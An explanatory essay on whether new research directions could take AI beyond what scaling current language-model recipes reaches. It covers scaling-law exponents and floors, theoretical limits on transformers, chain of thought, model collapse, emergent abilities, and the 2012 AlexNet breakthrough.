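# Can new research directions take machine intelligence to levels that scaling alone would not reach?

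## The question, the two positions and what would tell them apart

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do tasks that people do by thinking, such as understanding language, proving theorems, writing programs and planning. Several schools competed for most of the field's history, but since about 2018 one family of methods has pulled ahead. Its best-known products are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companies have made these models more capable mostly by making them bigger and training them on more text with more computing power ("compute").

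Some researchers expect that scaling current methods, with improvements along the way, will take machines to human-level intelligence and beyond. Others expect machines to reach further levels only through different ideas. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call this arguably the central disagreement among people who forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.

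### The current recipe

Developers build nearly all the leading language models through the same sequence of steps, which this report calls the current recipe. In the first step, pretraining, engineers feed an enormous body of mostly human-made text to a transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. The network has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. At each point in the text it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make later predictions slightly more accurate.

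Next, developers tune the model by training it to follow instructions and then applying reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the procedure strengthens whatever led to a reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the tasks have answers that a program can check, such as a proof or code. The news site Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* credits this form of training with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use. Developers then freeze the weights, so nothing a user later tells the model changes them. During use, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers and may search documents or run other software.

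*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how machine intelligence might develop beyond the human level, describes the same pipeline. It adds that over the past year the later training stages have started to use as much compute as pretraining, or more. Training in 2026 therefore differs from training in 2020 in method as well as scale.

Scaling, in the strict sense, means adding compute, data or parameters to a recipe without changing its methods. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year and spending on compute about 2.5-fold. Together, these have increased the compute used in the largest training runs roughly fourfold a year for a decade. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance, has improved about threefold a year. Genewein and colleagues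 multiply the three rates to estimate that "effective compute" grows about tenfold a year. This figure is useful for forecasting, but it doesn't measure scaling alone, because the threefold gain in efficiency comes from changes of method.

### Extensions and replacements

An orthogonal direction is a line of research whose gains do not come from scaling the recipe in use at the time. A direction can stop being orthogonal when it becomes part of the recipe. Reinforcement learning, for example, was DeepMind's main line of work before the transformer arrived, and it is now a standard stage in training language models.

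Some orthogonal directions are extensions, which add something to the recipe and leave its core in place. An example would be giving a language model a memory that persists from one conversation to the next. Other directions are replacements, which use a different core architecture or learning objective, such as a system that never predicts tokens.

Genewein and colleagues similarly distinguish evolutions of the current paradigm from paradigm shifts. Evolutions include near-unlimited context (the amount of text a model can take into account at once), training for decisions in interactive environments, and continual learning, which means acquiring lasting skills during use without losing earlier ones. Paradigm shifts are completely new architectures or optimisation procedures. Their speculative examples include spiking neurons on brain-like chips, analog computing, and using reinforcement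 learning instead of text prediction from the start. They think such shifts are nearly impossible to forecast and are likely to come as a response if the evolving paradigm reaches a limit.

The two lines differ in places. Genewein and colleagues count a topic as an evolution partly because a very large community already works on it with frontier-scale models. They therefore discuss Mamba, an architecture that does without the transformer's attention mechanism, among the evolutions, even though it replaces the core. World models, which predict how an environment will change, appear on both sides. Whether a direction keeps the core is the better test, because the size of a research community is a poor guide to how much of the recipe would stay the same.

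Much of the dispute depends on what kind of new idea people have in mind. Genewein and colleagues report a relatively broad consensus that the current recipe is insufficient for human-level AGI, and they expect it will have to evolve somewhat. But the pro-scaling position, as Sarma and colleagues describe it, already allows for tool use, document retrieval and incremental architectural improvements. The opponents closest to that position want targeted innovations on top of deep learning, so the two groups differ mainly on how big the missing pieces are. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is almost exactly between them. According to Transformer, he sees a roughly 50 per cent chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

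Nearly everyone favours new ideas if extensions count as new ideas, but many of the same people would be classed as favouring scaling if extensions counted as part of it. The sharper disagreement is over whether a replacement would open a new level, meaning a broad capability that the existing recipe would not reach at any affordable scale.

### What a new method can change

The case for scaling rests on a regularity that researchers call a scaling law. In its simplest form it reads

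L = E + A / C^a

where L is the model's prediction error, C the compute spent on training, E the floor (the error that remains however large the model becomes), A a constant, and a the exponent, which sets how fast error falls with scale. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that error falls as a power of model size, data and compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Later that year Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, fitted the version with a floor to images, video and mathematics problems. They read the floor as the entropy of the data, the unpredictability that even a perfect predictor would face. The rest, A / C^a, is the reducible error, the distance between the model and that perfect predictor.

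The exponents are small, so reducing the error takes large increases in compute. Halving the reducible error requires doubling C^a, which means multiplying compute by 2^(1/a). That factor is 2^20, or about a million, when a = 0.05, and 2^10, or about a thousand, when a = 0.10. If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, halving the error takes ten years in the first case and five in the second.

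Both values are close to published ones, but they do not represent a slow method and a fast one. Henighan and colleagues' figure for language, 0.048, comes from a fit with no floor, which treats all of the error as reducible. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) includes a survey of such fits in which pure power laws have exponents near 0.05, and the same data can yield a larger exponent when the fit covers only the reducible error. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) subtracted a floor and got 0.093 for a modern transformer. They also quote 0.154 from an earlier study that used different data and a different way of splitting text into tokens. At that value, halving the reducible error takes only about ninety times the compute. Two exponents are comparable only if they come from the same data and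 the same treatment of the floor.

A new method can alter the formula in three places, and the differences between them decide what it is worth.

If a new method lowers the constant A, it reaches any given error with a fixed fraction of the compute the old method needed, at any scale. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Muon, a new optimiser (the rule that turns errors into changes of the weights) that improves compute efficiency by about 40 per cent across scales. A laboratory without Muon could get the same results by buying about 1.4 times the compute.

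With a higher exponent, by contrast, the proportional saving in compute grows with the budget. If a new method had an exponent of 0.10 against the old method's 0.05, with the same floor, the saving would grow as the square root of the old method's compute, so each hundredfold increase in that compute would multiply the saving by ten. Eventually the old method would need more compute than anyone could pay for to match the new one.

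A lower floor would be a more drastic change, because the new method could reach a range of performance that the old one could not reach on any budget. If the floor is the entropy of the data, as Henighan and colleagues interpret it, no method can get below it. But they say this interpretation assumes that an infinitely large transformer could model the data exactly, which is close to the point in dispute. The floor also depends on what the model can see. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that the unpredictability of the next token falls as a power of the length of the preceding text. If that is right, a model limited to short passages has a higher floor than one that can use long passages, so extending the context lowers the floor without changing the core.

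Only changes to the exponent or the floor could lead to a new level. Lowering the constant is equivalent to multiplying compute by a fixed factor, which ordinary scaling can also do. In principle, the constant could fall so far that nobody could afford the equivalent compute, but the gains recorded so far are modest. The scale-independent changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested were together equivalent to less than a tenfold increase in compute, or under two years of growth in training compute.

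Even a better exponent or a lower floor would not by itself establish a new level, because the formula describes prediction error and a new level is a matter of capability. Henighan and colleagues found that the two can diverge in either direction. When they fine-tuned image models to classify pictures, accuracy kept improving with size after the models' own prediction error had levelled off. On mathematics problems harder than those in training, larger models did better only to the extent that they also did better on the training problems, so size brought no extra benefit for what the paper calls strong generalisation. These models were small by present standards, so the second result is no guide to what today's systems can do, but it shows that prediction error can fall without settling whether a model has reached a new level of capability.

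### Can a method move the exponent at all?

In the position paper *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that new research cannot take models of the present type beyond the levels that scaling would reach. They trace the exponents in the scaling laws to generic mechanisms in how transformers learn and store information. Error falls with the cube root of the training data, and in inverse proportion to the network's width and also to its depth. The number of parameters grows as width squared times depth, so if width and depth grow in proportion, error falls with the cube root of the parameter count. Compute is proportional to parameters times data. If both grow in step, each grows as the square root of compute, and error falls as C^(-1/6). On this account, better architectures and better data change only the coefficients. Liu and Gore leave room for other "universality classes"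 with better exponents, though they do not know which exist.

Chen and colleagues report the opposite from their experiments. They tuned each architecture separately and compared them by a compute multiplier, which is how many times as much compute a standard transformer needs to reach the same error. A multiplier that stays flat as compute grows means a better constant, while one that rises means a better exponent. For a transformer that grows deeper partway through training, the multiplier rose from 1.30 at 10^18 arithmetic operations to 1.55 at 10^20. I take the rise seriously because a larger run outside the fitted range landed on the predicted curve. But the projected gain is small. At 10^25 operations, which they give as the budget of a modern pretraining run, they project a multiplier of 2.7. That is less than one year's growth in compute, so even with a better exponent, this architecture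 is very far from opening a new level.

The evidence on optimisers is thinner. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) measured an exponent of about 0.31 with one optimiser and 0.12 with plain gradient descent. They used random-feature regression, a simplified mathematical stand-in for neural networks, and leave open whether the effect carries over to large language models. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) reports that fitting each optimiser separately gave unreliable numbers, and that a law with shared exponents was much more stable. Sharing exponents is sensible for planning a training run, but it assumes that optimisers change only the constant. Chen and colleagues similarly assumed a shared floor. They estimated it once, on the standard transformer, and used that value for every variant, so their comparison could not have identified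 a lower floor.

### The two arguments

The argument for staying with the present core goes roughly like this, on the account that Sarma and colleagues give:

- Error has fallen predictably over many orders of magnitude, and no principle marks a scale at which the fall should stop.
- Broad skills have emerged as models grew, which suggests that the models are learning something general.
- Synthetic data and better training techniques can make up for the shortage of human-made text, and developers can add tools, retrieval and step-by-step reasoning around the core.
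- So the present core, scaled and extended, is sufficient.

Sarma and colleagues name Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as someone who holds this view. Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, defended a version of it in a debate reported by The Decoder. Brown compared next-token prediction to biological evolution, in which a simple rule produces complexity at great scale. He pointed to models solving Olympiad mathematics problems that were not in their training data, and he saw no sign of saturation.

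The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Scaling laws describe how prediction error falls with scale. There is strong evidence that skills have improved as error fell in the past, but the laws don't guarantee that this will continue.

The opposing argument starts from what intelligence requires:

- General intelligence needs a model of how the world responds to action, the ability to plan with it, and the ability to learn from modest experience.
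- Predicting the next token of human text does not supply these.
- A larger model with the same objective gets better at the same objective.
- So a further level needs a different architecture or a different way of learning.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is the best-known proponent of this position. In the same debate, he argued that token prediction works for language because a vocabulary is finite, so a model can give every possible next token a probability. A model can't do this for a real scene, he said, because the scene could continue in endless ways. He proposes that systems predict abstract summaries of the world instead.

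Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, holds a milder view. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he sees an age of research from about 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and then a return to research. He expects the new research to use very large computers, so he is not proposing to give up scale.

This second argument is weakest in its claim that token prediction does not supply what intelligence needs. The evidence for that claim is largely that current models do some things badly, and those failures count for much only if larger models share them. Sarma and colleagues mention a stronger version, that systems built on current architectures could not even invent the architectures that would succeed. If that version is false, both camps could be partly right, because scaled systems might invent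 the new architectures themselves.

### Four observations that would separate them

The two positions predict different things in at least four places.

| Observation | If the present core plus extensions is enough | If a replacement is needed |
|---|---|---|
| A skill stays flat as scale grows | Rare, and the next extension cures it | Persistent, wherever the missing faculty matters |
| A method shows a better exponent at equal compute | Comes from changes within the transformer, if at all | Comes from a different core |
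| A small rival beats frontier systems on general tasks | Does not happen | Happens once the right idea is found |
| New ideas end up inside the recipe | The normal fate of a good idea | True of minor ideas, but the decisive one does not fit |

None of these is easy to interpret, because whether a skill looks flat depends on how it is scored. Sarma and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which apparent jumps in ability vanished once the researchers scored models on the probability they gave to the right answer rather than on all-or-nothing success. All-or-nothing scoring can also make a slowly improving skill look flat for years. As a better test, Sarma and colleagues suggest checking whether training runs that cost $10 billion or more bring robust performance on unfamiliar reasoning, causal inference and long multistep problems. More benchmark gains would not settle the question, since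 both sides expect them.

Comparisons at equal compute are reliable only if each model is well tuned. When Chen and colleagues ran one of their variants with the standard transformer's settings, its gain in scaling exponent disappeared. A rival architecture that scales badly in a trial may therefore have had the wrong settings. Their positive results come from changes that keep the transformer in place, so they support extending it but don't show whether replacing it would help.

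The most striking evidence would be a small system that rivals frontier systems. It would have to be a general system, because a chess program that beats a language model at chess proves nothing. Chen and colleagues mention some near misses. Small recursive models, which pass their internal state through the same layers repeatedly, have matched the leading systems of their time on particular reasoning tasks with far fewer parameters. A one-billion-parameter model called HRM-Text, trained for about $1,500, was competitive on reasoning benchmarks with open models two to seven times its size. But open models of that size are not frontier systems, and HRM-Text trained on pairs of instructions and responses rather than raw text, so it is hard to tell how much the architecture contributed.

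Absorption is the most ambiguous of the four, because both camps can cite it as evidence. When reinforcement learning became a stage in the training recipe, and reasoning models followed, one side could say that scaling had continued and the other that scaling had needed a new idea. There may be more such cases. According to Transformer, OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 transformer paper, to study new architectures. If he finds one, OpenAI will presumably train it at enormous scale, and both camps will again be able to claim the credit.

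### The missing counterfactual

To settle that argument, someone would have to train a past year's recipe, unchanged, on today's budget. A laboratory with such a budget has good reason to spend it on its best current methods instead. As a result, methods have improved as scale has grown, and nobody observes the effect of scaling alone.

Gundlach and colleagues show how much this complicates the record. An earlier study had estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They tried to account for that factor by removing innovations from small models and measuring the loss. The changes they tested explained less than a tenfold gain, and adding estimates from the literature for other changes brought the total to less than a hundredfold. They argue that most of the gap comes from a very few changes whose advantage grows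 with scale. The largest is the move to the transformer from the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time. When they extrapolate to 2023 compute budgets, that move alone gives a 352-fold gain, within a total of 3,360-fold. The extrapolation is long, since their largest models had under 30 million parameters, and they acknowledge that the figures are sensitive to the LSTM's scaling exponent.

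If they are even roughly right, the question of how much progress came from ideas and how much from compute has no single answer, because the 352-fold gain required large budgets, which would have achieved much less without the transformer. The result also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues measure how the efficiency of one series of modern models (transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token) changes as compute grows. The models' advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year, while their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two.

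Researchers had to discover how to scale well. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most additional compute into larger models and relatively little into more data. In 2022, a DeepMind team found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. A laboratory that only scaled the 2020 recipe would have put too much of its compute into model size and too little into data. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the correction was worth a 3.7-fold gain by 2023.

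Training data fits neither position neatly, because adding more text is scaling, while choosing better text changes the method but not the architecture. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared advances in model design from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model, with advances in training text over roughly the same years. The text datasets ranged from one of about 9 billion tokens to far larger and more carefully filtered ones. The data accounted for most of the gain, although Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that the model work hardly mattered. Epoch AI likewise suggests in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that most measured software progress might come from data quality, but warns that relaxing some of the assumptions could shift some estimates by close to a factor of ten.

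The missing counterfactual also affects ideas that were never tested at scale. Researchers try new methods on small models because that is what they can afford. Chen and colleagues note that some methods help small models but lose their advantage in larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues raise the reverse possibility, that a method could do worse than the transformer at small scale but better at large scale, and researchers would reject it after a cheap trial. They think another architecture might need something like the years of collective work that went into scaling the transformer before anyone could judge it fairly.

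## What theory says scaling can and cannot reach

Nobody can test scaling alone by rerunning the past decade with the methods unchanged, but a proof does not need that experiment. A theorem about every transformer of a certain type also applies to those too expensive for any laboratory to build. Theorists have proved several such results in recent years, and the clearest concerns how many sequential steps a transformer can perform.

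### A limit on answers given in one pass

A transformer processes text in layers. Each layer works on all the tokens at once, starting from the results of the layer below. A model with 80 layers can do many computations in parallel, but it can take no more steps in sequence for an input of a hundred thousand tokens than for one of ten.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, made this precise by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC0 contains the problems solvable by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input grows, whose size grows no faster than a polynomial in the input's length, and whose gates can check whether at least k of their inputs are on. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that such circuits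 can simulate any fixed-depth transformer that answers in one pass and stores its numbers with about log n bits for an input of n tokens. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the bound to far higher precision than is practical, so the limit does not come from coarse arithmetic.

The bound matters only if useful problems lie outside TC0, and nobody has proved that any polynomial-time problem does. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) lists this as an open question. The standard conjecture is that TC0 is smaller than NC1, a class whose circuit depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. The impossibility results about tracking steps all depend on that conjecture.

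### Following swaps among five balls

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives a simple example. Five balls, A to E, start in positions 1 to 5, and a text lists three swaps, first of the balls in positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2. The arrangement goes from ABCDE to CBADE, then CBEDA, then CDEBA, so E ends in position 3. If the first two swaps had come in the opposite order, E would have ended in position 1.

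Five objects have only 120 possible arrangements, and a person can follow any number of rearrangements by writing down the current one and updating it each time. A transformer has trouble when there are many updates. Some tasks of this kind have a shortcut. For example, a light that starts off will be on if its switch has been flipped an odd number of times, and a shallow circuit can check this because the order of the flips doesn't matter. The order does matter when rearranging five objects, and David Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking their arrangement is as hard as any problem in the class NC1. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that any other state-tracking task in that class can be converted into this one.

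If the conjecture holds, no transformer of fixed depth can answer correctly in one pass for lists of every length. Merrill and colleagues find the same structure in running Python code, following who holds what in a story, and tracking chess moves written as pairs of squares.

Making the model wider does not help, because a fixed-depth transformer stays inside TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with input length, as Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*. A little extra depth does, because two successive swaps combine into one rearrangement. The layers can merge the list of swaps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, reducing 1,024 swaps to one rearrangement in ten rounds. Depth therefore only has to grow with the logarithm of the length. A looped or universal transformer gets this depth by running the same block of layers repeatedly.

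Merrill and Sabharwal also trained ordinary transformers on a close relative of the swapping task. For each combination of depth and width, they recorded the longest sequence on which the best run stayed at least 95 per cent accurate. At a width of 512, doubling that length took about 4.8 more layers. In a six-layer model, doubling the width added about seven steps. On their fitted lines, a 24-layer model manages roughly 310 steps, and a six-layer model would need a width of several hundred trillion to match it. They tested widths only up to 1,024, so that last figure is an extreme extrapolation, but it illustrates how impractical it would be to make up for missing depth with width on this task.

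Models of realistic depth can handle long inputs before they reach this limit. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that for any problem of this type, some d-layer transformer can handle inputs of up to about 2^((d−9)/4) tokens. That is about 54 tokens for 32 layers and about 220,000 for 80 (their introduction gives figures about twice as high). Developers usually add layers when they enlarge a model, so ordinary scaling already partly addresses the limit.

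Replacing the transformer might help, depending on the replacement. Merrill and colleagues proved that Mamba, one of the best-known alternatives to the transformer, is also confined to TC0, as is S4, another state-space model. Their designers meant both to carry a running state, but in experiments both needed more layers as the sequences grew, just as transformers did. Recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, are the older architecture that the transformer displaced. One of them learned the task with a single layer and handled every length tested.

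A recurrent network has to finish one token before it starts the next, which makes it slow to train on hardware built for parallel work. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any architecture as parallel as the transformer has similar limits, and they see this as a potential weakness of scaling itself. They also mention, without evidence either way, that these limits might help models learn by narrowing the range of solutions. A possible compromise is a modified state-space model that Merrill and colleagues built, in which each input controls how the state changes. It learned the task with one layer and is still fairly parallel, but they left open whether it would work in a large language model.

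### Writing the steps down

Current models already use the other way around the limit, which is to write out intermediate steps, a practice called chain of thought. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next pass. For the five balls, it can write the order after each swap (CBADE, CBEDA, CDEBA and so on). Each new order depends only on the previous one and the next swap, so computing it takes very little depth.

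Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much the number of written steps matters. With later refinements that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect, the results are roughly these:

| Steps written for an input of n tokens | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Only problems in TC0 |
| About n | At least everything that a machine with finitely many internal states can solve, including the swaps |
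| A polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything that a Turing machine, the standard model of a general computer, can solve |

Some of these proofs use slightly idealised transformers. The last result, however, now also covers the softmax attention that real models use.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of written intermediate steps on small transformers. When the models had to compose permutations of five objects without writing anything down, they mostly scored about 20 per cent, no better than guessing one number out of five. With written steps, they solved the task well. Since the steps might simply have given the models more to learn from, Li and colleagues also trained models on the same intermediate results as target answers, but did not let them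 read the results back in. Those models failed too, so the gain seems to come from the extra sequential computation rather than the extra information.

A laboratory that kept widening a shallow model that answers in one pass would never have reached a skill that becomes easy when the model writes out its steps. But writing out steps extends the existing model rather than replacing it, so anyone using this theorem to argue for a replacement has to argue from efficiency. Looping needs a number of rounds proportional to log n, whereas writing needs about n steps, and Merrill and Sabharwal concede that polynomially many passes through a large model are probably impractical.

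### What training finds

These theorems concern what a network can express, meaning whether some setting of its weights solves the problem. Training has to find that setting, and it often doesn't. The standard example is parity, the light-switch problem. Parity lies in TC0, so depth should be no obstacle, yet *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) found that small transformers could not even fit their training examples.

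*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) offers an explanation of why transformers struggle to learn parity. Flipping any single bit of the input changes the parity, and a transformer that computes such a sensitive function has to sit in a very steep minimum of the error, where a slight change to its weights ruins the solution. This makes it hard for training to settle there. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that parity is unlearnable for long enough inputs. The proof uses the fact that randomly initialised transformers almost surely have many inputs where no single bit flip affects the output, while parity has no such inputs. The condition on length matters, since Li and colleagues report that one layer was sufficient for parity in their own experiments.

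Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories of what transformers can do against what transformers learned in training. No theory matched all the results. Predictions that a task would be hard were much more reliable than predictions that it would be easy, because "easy" predictions usually rest on weights that a theorist set by hand, or only on the lack of a proof that the task is impossible. Some "hard" predictions were also wrong. Theories that let each attention head attend to only one position imply that a transformer can't tell which of two symbols is more common, but small transformers learned to do this, even on inputs longer than those they had trained on.

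An architecture may be able to compute things that it does not learn in training, which weakens a common argument on each side of the scaling debate. Transformers can compute anything if they can write unlimited steps, but more training will not necessarily teach them everything. When a trained model fails at a task, the same architecture may still be capable of it with better data or a better training method.

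### Does imitation stop at human level?

In pretraining, a model learns to predict what people wrote. A perfect predictor would reproduce the distribution of human writing, mistakes included, so scaling seems able to produce at best a very good copy of a person.

The first problem with this argument is that a model learns from many people at once. Suppose that in some chess position 40 per cent of players find the best move and the other 60 per cent split evenly among six worse ones. A model that samples moves in those proportions plays the best one 40 per cent of the time, but a model that always picks the most probable move plays it every time. Edwin Zhang and colleagues observed this effect in a 2024 paper, *Transcendence*. Their transformer, trained on games by players rated up to 1000, played at about 1500 when it chose its most probable moves. But a model trained on players rated up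 to 1500 did not surpass them, which the paper attributes to less variety in the data. Picking the most probable move removes mistakes that differ from player to player, but it can't correct a mistake that most players share or find a move that none of them would consider.

A second objection is that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it, as Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2023 essay, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. Someone can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the factors, but a model has to factorise the product to predict them. Similarly, researchers write a paper's results section by recording what they observed, while a model has to work out the results. The training objective therefore still rewards improvement beyond human level, though the steep minima around parity are a reason to doubt that training gets that far.

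The ceiling argument also assumes that all the data come from people. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, learned by playing against itself. According to American Scientist's *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (2019), AlphaZero took 9 hours to reach grandmaster level in chess and 13 days to learn Go. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past a shortage of good human data relatively smoothly by training systems on data from their own interactions, in simulations and in the real world.

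Training on self-generated data can cause what researchers call model collapse. If a phrase appears in one document out of 10,000 and a model generates 10,000 documents, there is about a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains the phrase. If none does, a successor trained only on those documents cannot learn it. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed the effect by training several generations of a small language model, each on the output of the one before. Predictions got steadily worse, though far less so when they kept a tenth of the original data.

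The amount of damage depends on whether the old data is kept. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, also from 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared what happens when each generation's output replaces the existing data and when it is added to that data. In linear regression, which is simple enough to calculate exactly, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if the data is replaced, but never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times its initial value if the data accumulates. Experiments with language models showed the same contrast. However, accumulation only prevents decline. To improve on its data, a system needs information from elsewhere, such as the rules of Go or a program that rejects false proofs. The imitation ceiling is therefore a fair worry about pretraining alone, but a much weaker claim about training that includes reinforcement learning with verifiable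 rewards.

### Smooth errors and sudden skills

Scaling laws describe a smooth fall in average prediction error, but some skills seem not to improve as smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models scored near chance and scores rose sharply beyond a certain model size. The paper defined an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results.

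Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They blamed all-or-nothing scoring, since the jumps in arithmetic vanished under graded scores. Take an answer 20 tokens long that earns credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its score is p^20:

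| Accuracy per token | Share of answers fully right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

The left-hand column improves gradually, while the right-hand one seems to improve suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities on a large benchmark appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

This explains many of the jumps, but I don't think it settles the matter. All-or-nothing scoring is often the right kind, since a program with one wrong character may not run. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until pretraining error fell below a threshold, and then rose, even when they used continuous scores. Models of different sizes with the same pretraining error also performed about equally well. Average error can also hide progress on rare skills. If a skill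 affects one token in 100,000, and mastering it cuts the error on those tokens by 5 units, the average falls by 0.00005, which is too little to notice on a scaling curve.

In 2024, Schaeffer and other colleagues also found that a multiple-choice score depends on how much probability a model gives to the particular wrong answers on offer, which is hard to predict from how well it predicts the right one. A smooth fall in a model's error therefore does not guarantee that a given skill will improve smoothly, or at all.

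### Is intelligence computable?

A more radical claim is that no program could be intelligent. An essay in American Scientist ranks machines by what they can learn, from fixed automation at the bottom, through neural networks and self-play, up to creative machines and machines that reason and understand. It notes that no machine had reached the top two levels by 2019 and concludes that human intelligence is not computable. This doesn't follow, because showing that a function is non-computable requires a proof that no program could compute it, and such a proof needs a defined function. The essay deliberately avoids defining intelligence, and what nobody had built by 2019 is little evidence of what anyone could build. The essay also argues that intelligence depends on social life and language. Even if so, that is a reason to place machines among people and has no bearing on computability.

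Roger Penrose made a more rigorous attempt in his 1989 book *The Emperor's New Mind*. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic has a true statement that it cannot prove. Penrose argued that human mathematicians can see that the statement is true, so their thinking cannot be such a system. The usual reply is that people can see that the statement is true only if they know the system is consistent, and they have no way to know this about a system as complicated as their own reasoning.

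The endpoint of machine intelligence that Genewein and colleagues call Universal AI has a formal model, AIXI, which their co-author Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. No computer can run AIXI exactly, because it weighs every program that might be generating its surroundings. People can't do this either, so the result rules out perfect intelligence but not human-level intelligence. Over a finite life a person meets finitely many distinguishable situations, and an enormous table could list what that person would do in each. The practical obstacles are size and efficiency. Non-computability would not favour new research over scaling, because a replacement for the transformer would also be a program.

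### From idealised models to deployed systems

The one-pass theorem assumes inputs of unlimited length, a model of fixed depth, and correct answers in every case. It does not rule out a model that is right on all the lists anyone will ever give it, or on nearly all of them. Merrill and Sabharwal also note that a model that reads its own earlier output falls outside their formal setting. Today's leading systems do this routinely, and they can also run software. Such a system can follow a million swaps by writing a ten-line program and running it on an ordinary computer.

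The positive theorems are idealised as well. Real models have a fixed context window (Kolaitis and Sengupta give the example of 256,000 tokens), so they cannot keep an unlimited record of their steps. A file that the system can read and write removes most of that restriction, but small errors still accumulate. A model that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time and cannot correct its mistakes completes 1,000 steps without an error only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.99 per cent accuracy per step, the figure is 90 per cent. Theorems about circuits don't establish how reliable a trained model will become, or at what cost. Altabaa and colleagues also found that pretrained language models behave differently even from small transformers trained from scratch on the same tasks.

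## How earlier jumps in machine intelligence came about

Theorems don't settle how trained systems will perform in practice, so supporters of scaling and supporters of new research also appeal to history. Machine intelligence made several jumps before 2024, each combining a method with a great deal of compute, and the two camps disagree about which mattered more. To judge between them, it helps to know how old each method was when it succeeded, and whether it was useful by itself or because it made scaling possible.

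### Images, 2012

In the ImageNet competition, which began in 2010, teams wrote programs to label photographs. For the first two years, every team got at least a quarter of the labels wrong. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet got only 16.4 per cent wrong, while every rival got at least 25 per cent wrong, according to *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* by the research group AI Impacts.

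Very little in AlexNet's design was new. It was a convolutional network, which detects the same small patterns in every part of an image and combines them into larger ones over several layers. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates this kind of network to 1982. By 1989 Yann LeCun had combined it with backpropagation, the procedure for calculating how to adjust each weight. Researchers invented backpropagation in 1963 and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988.

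AlexNet's main advantage was that its designers could train a large network. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton describe a model with 60 million parameters that learned from 1.3 million images. They trained it on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that manufacturers had developed for video games. GPUs do many simple multiplications at once, and these make up most of the computation in a neural network. Hooker notes that Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to recognise cats in 2012, and that a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

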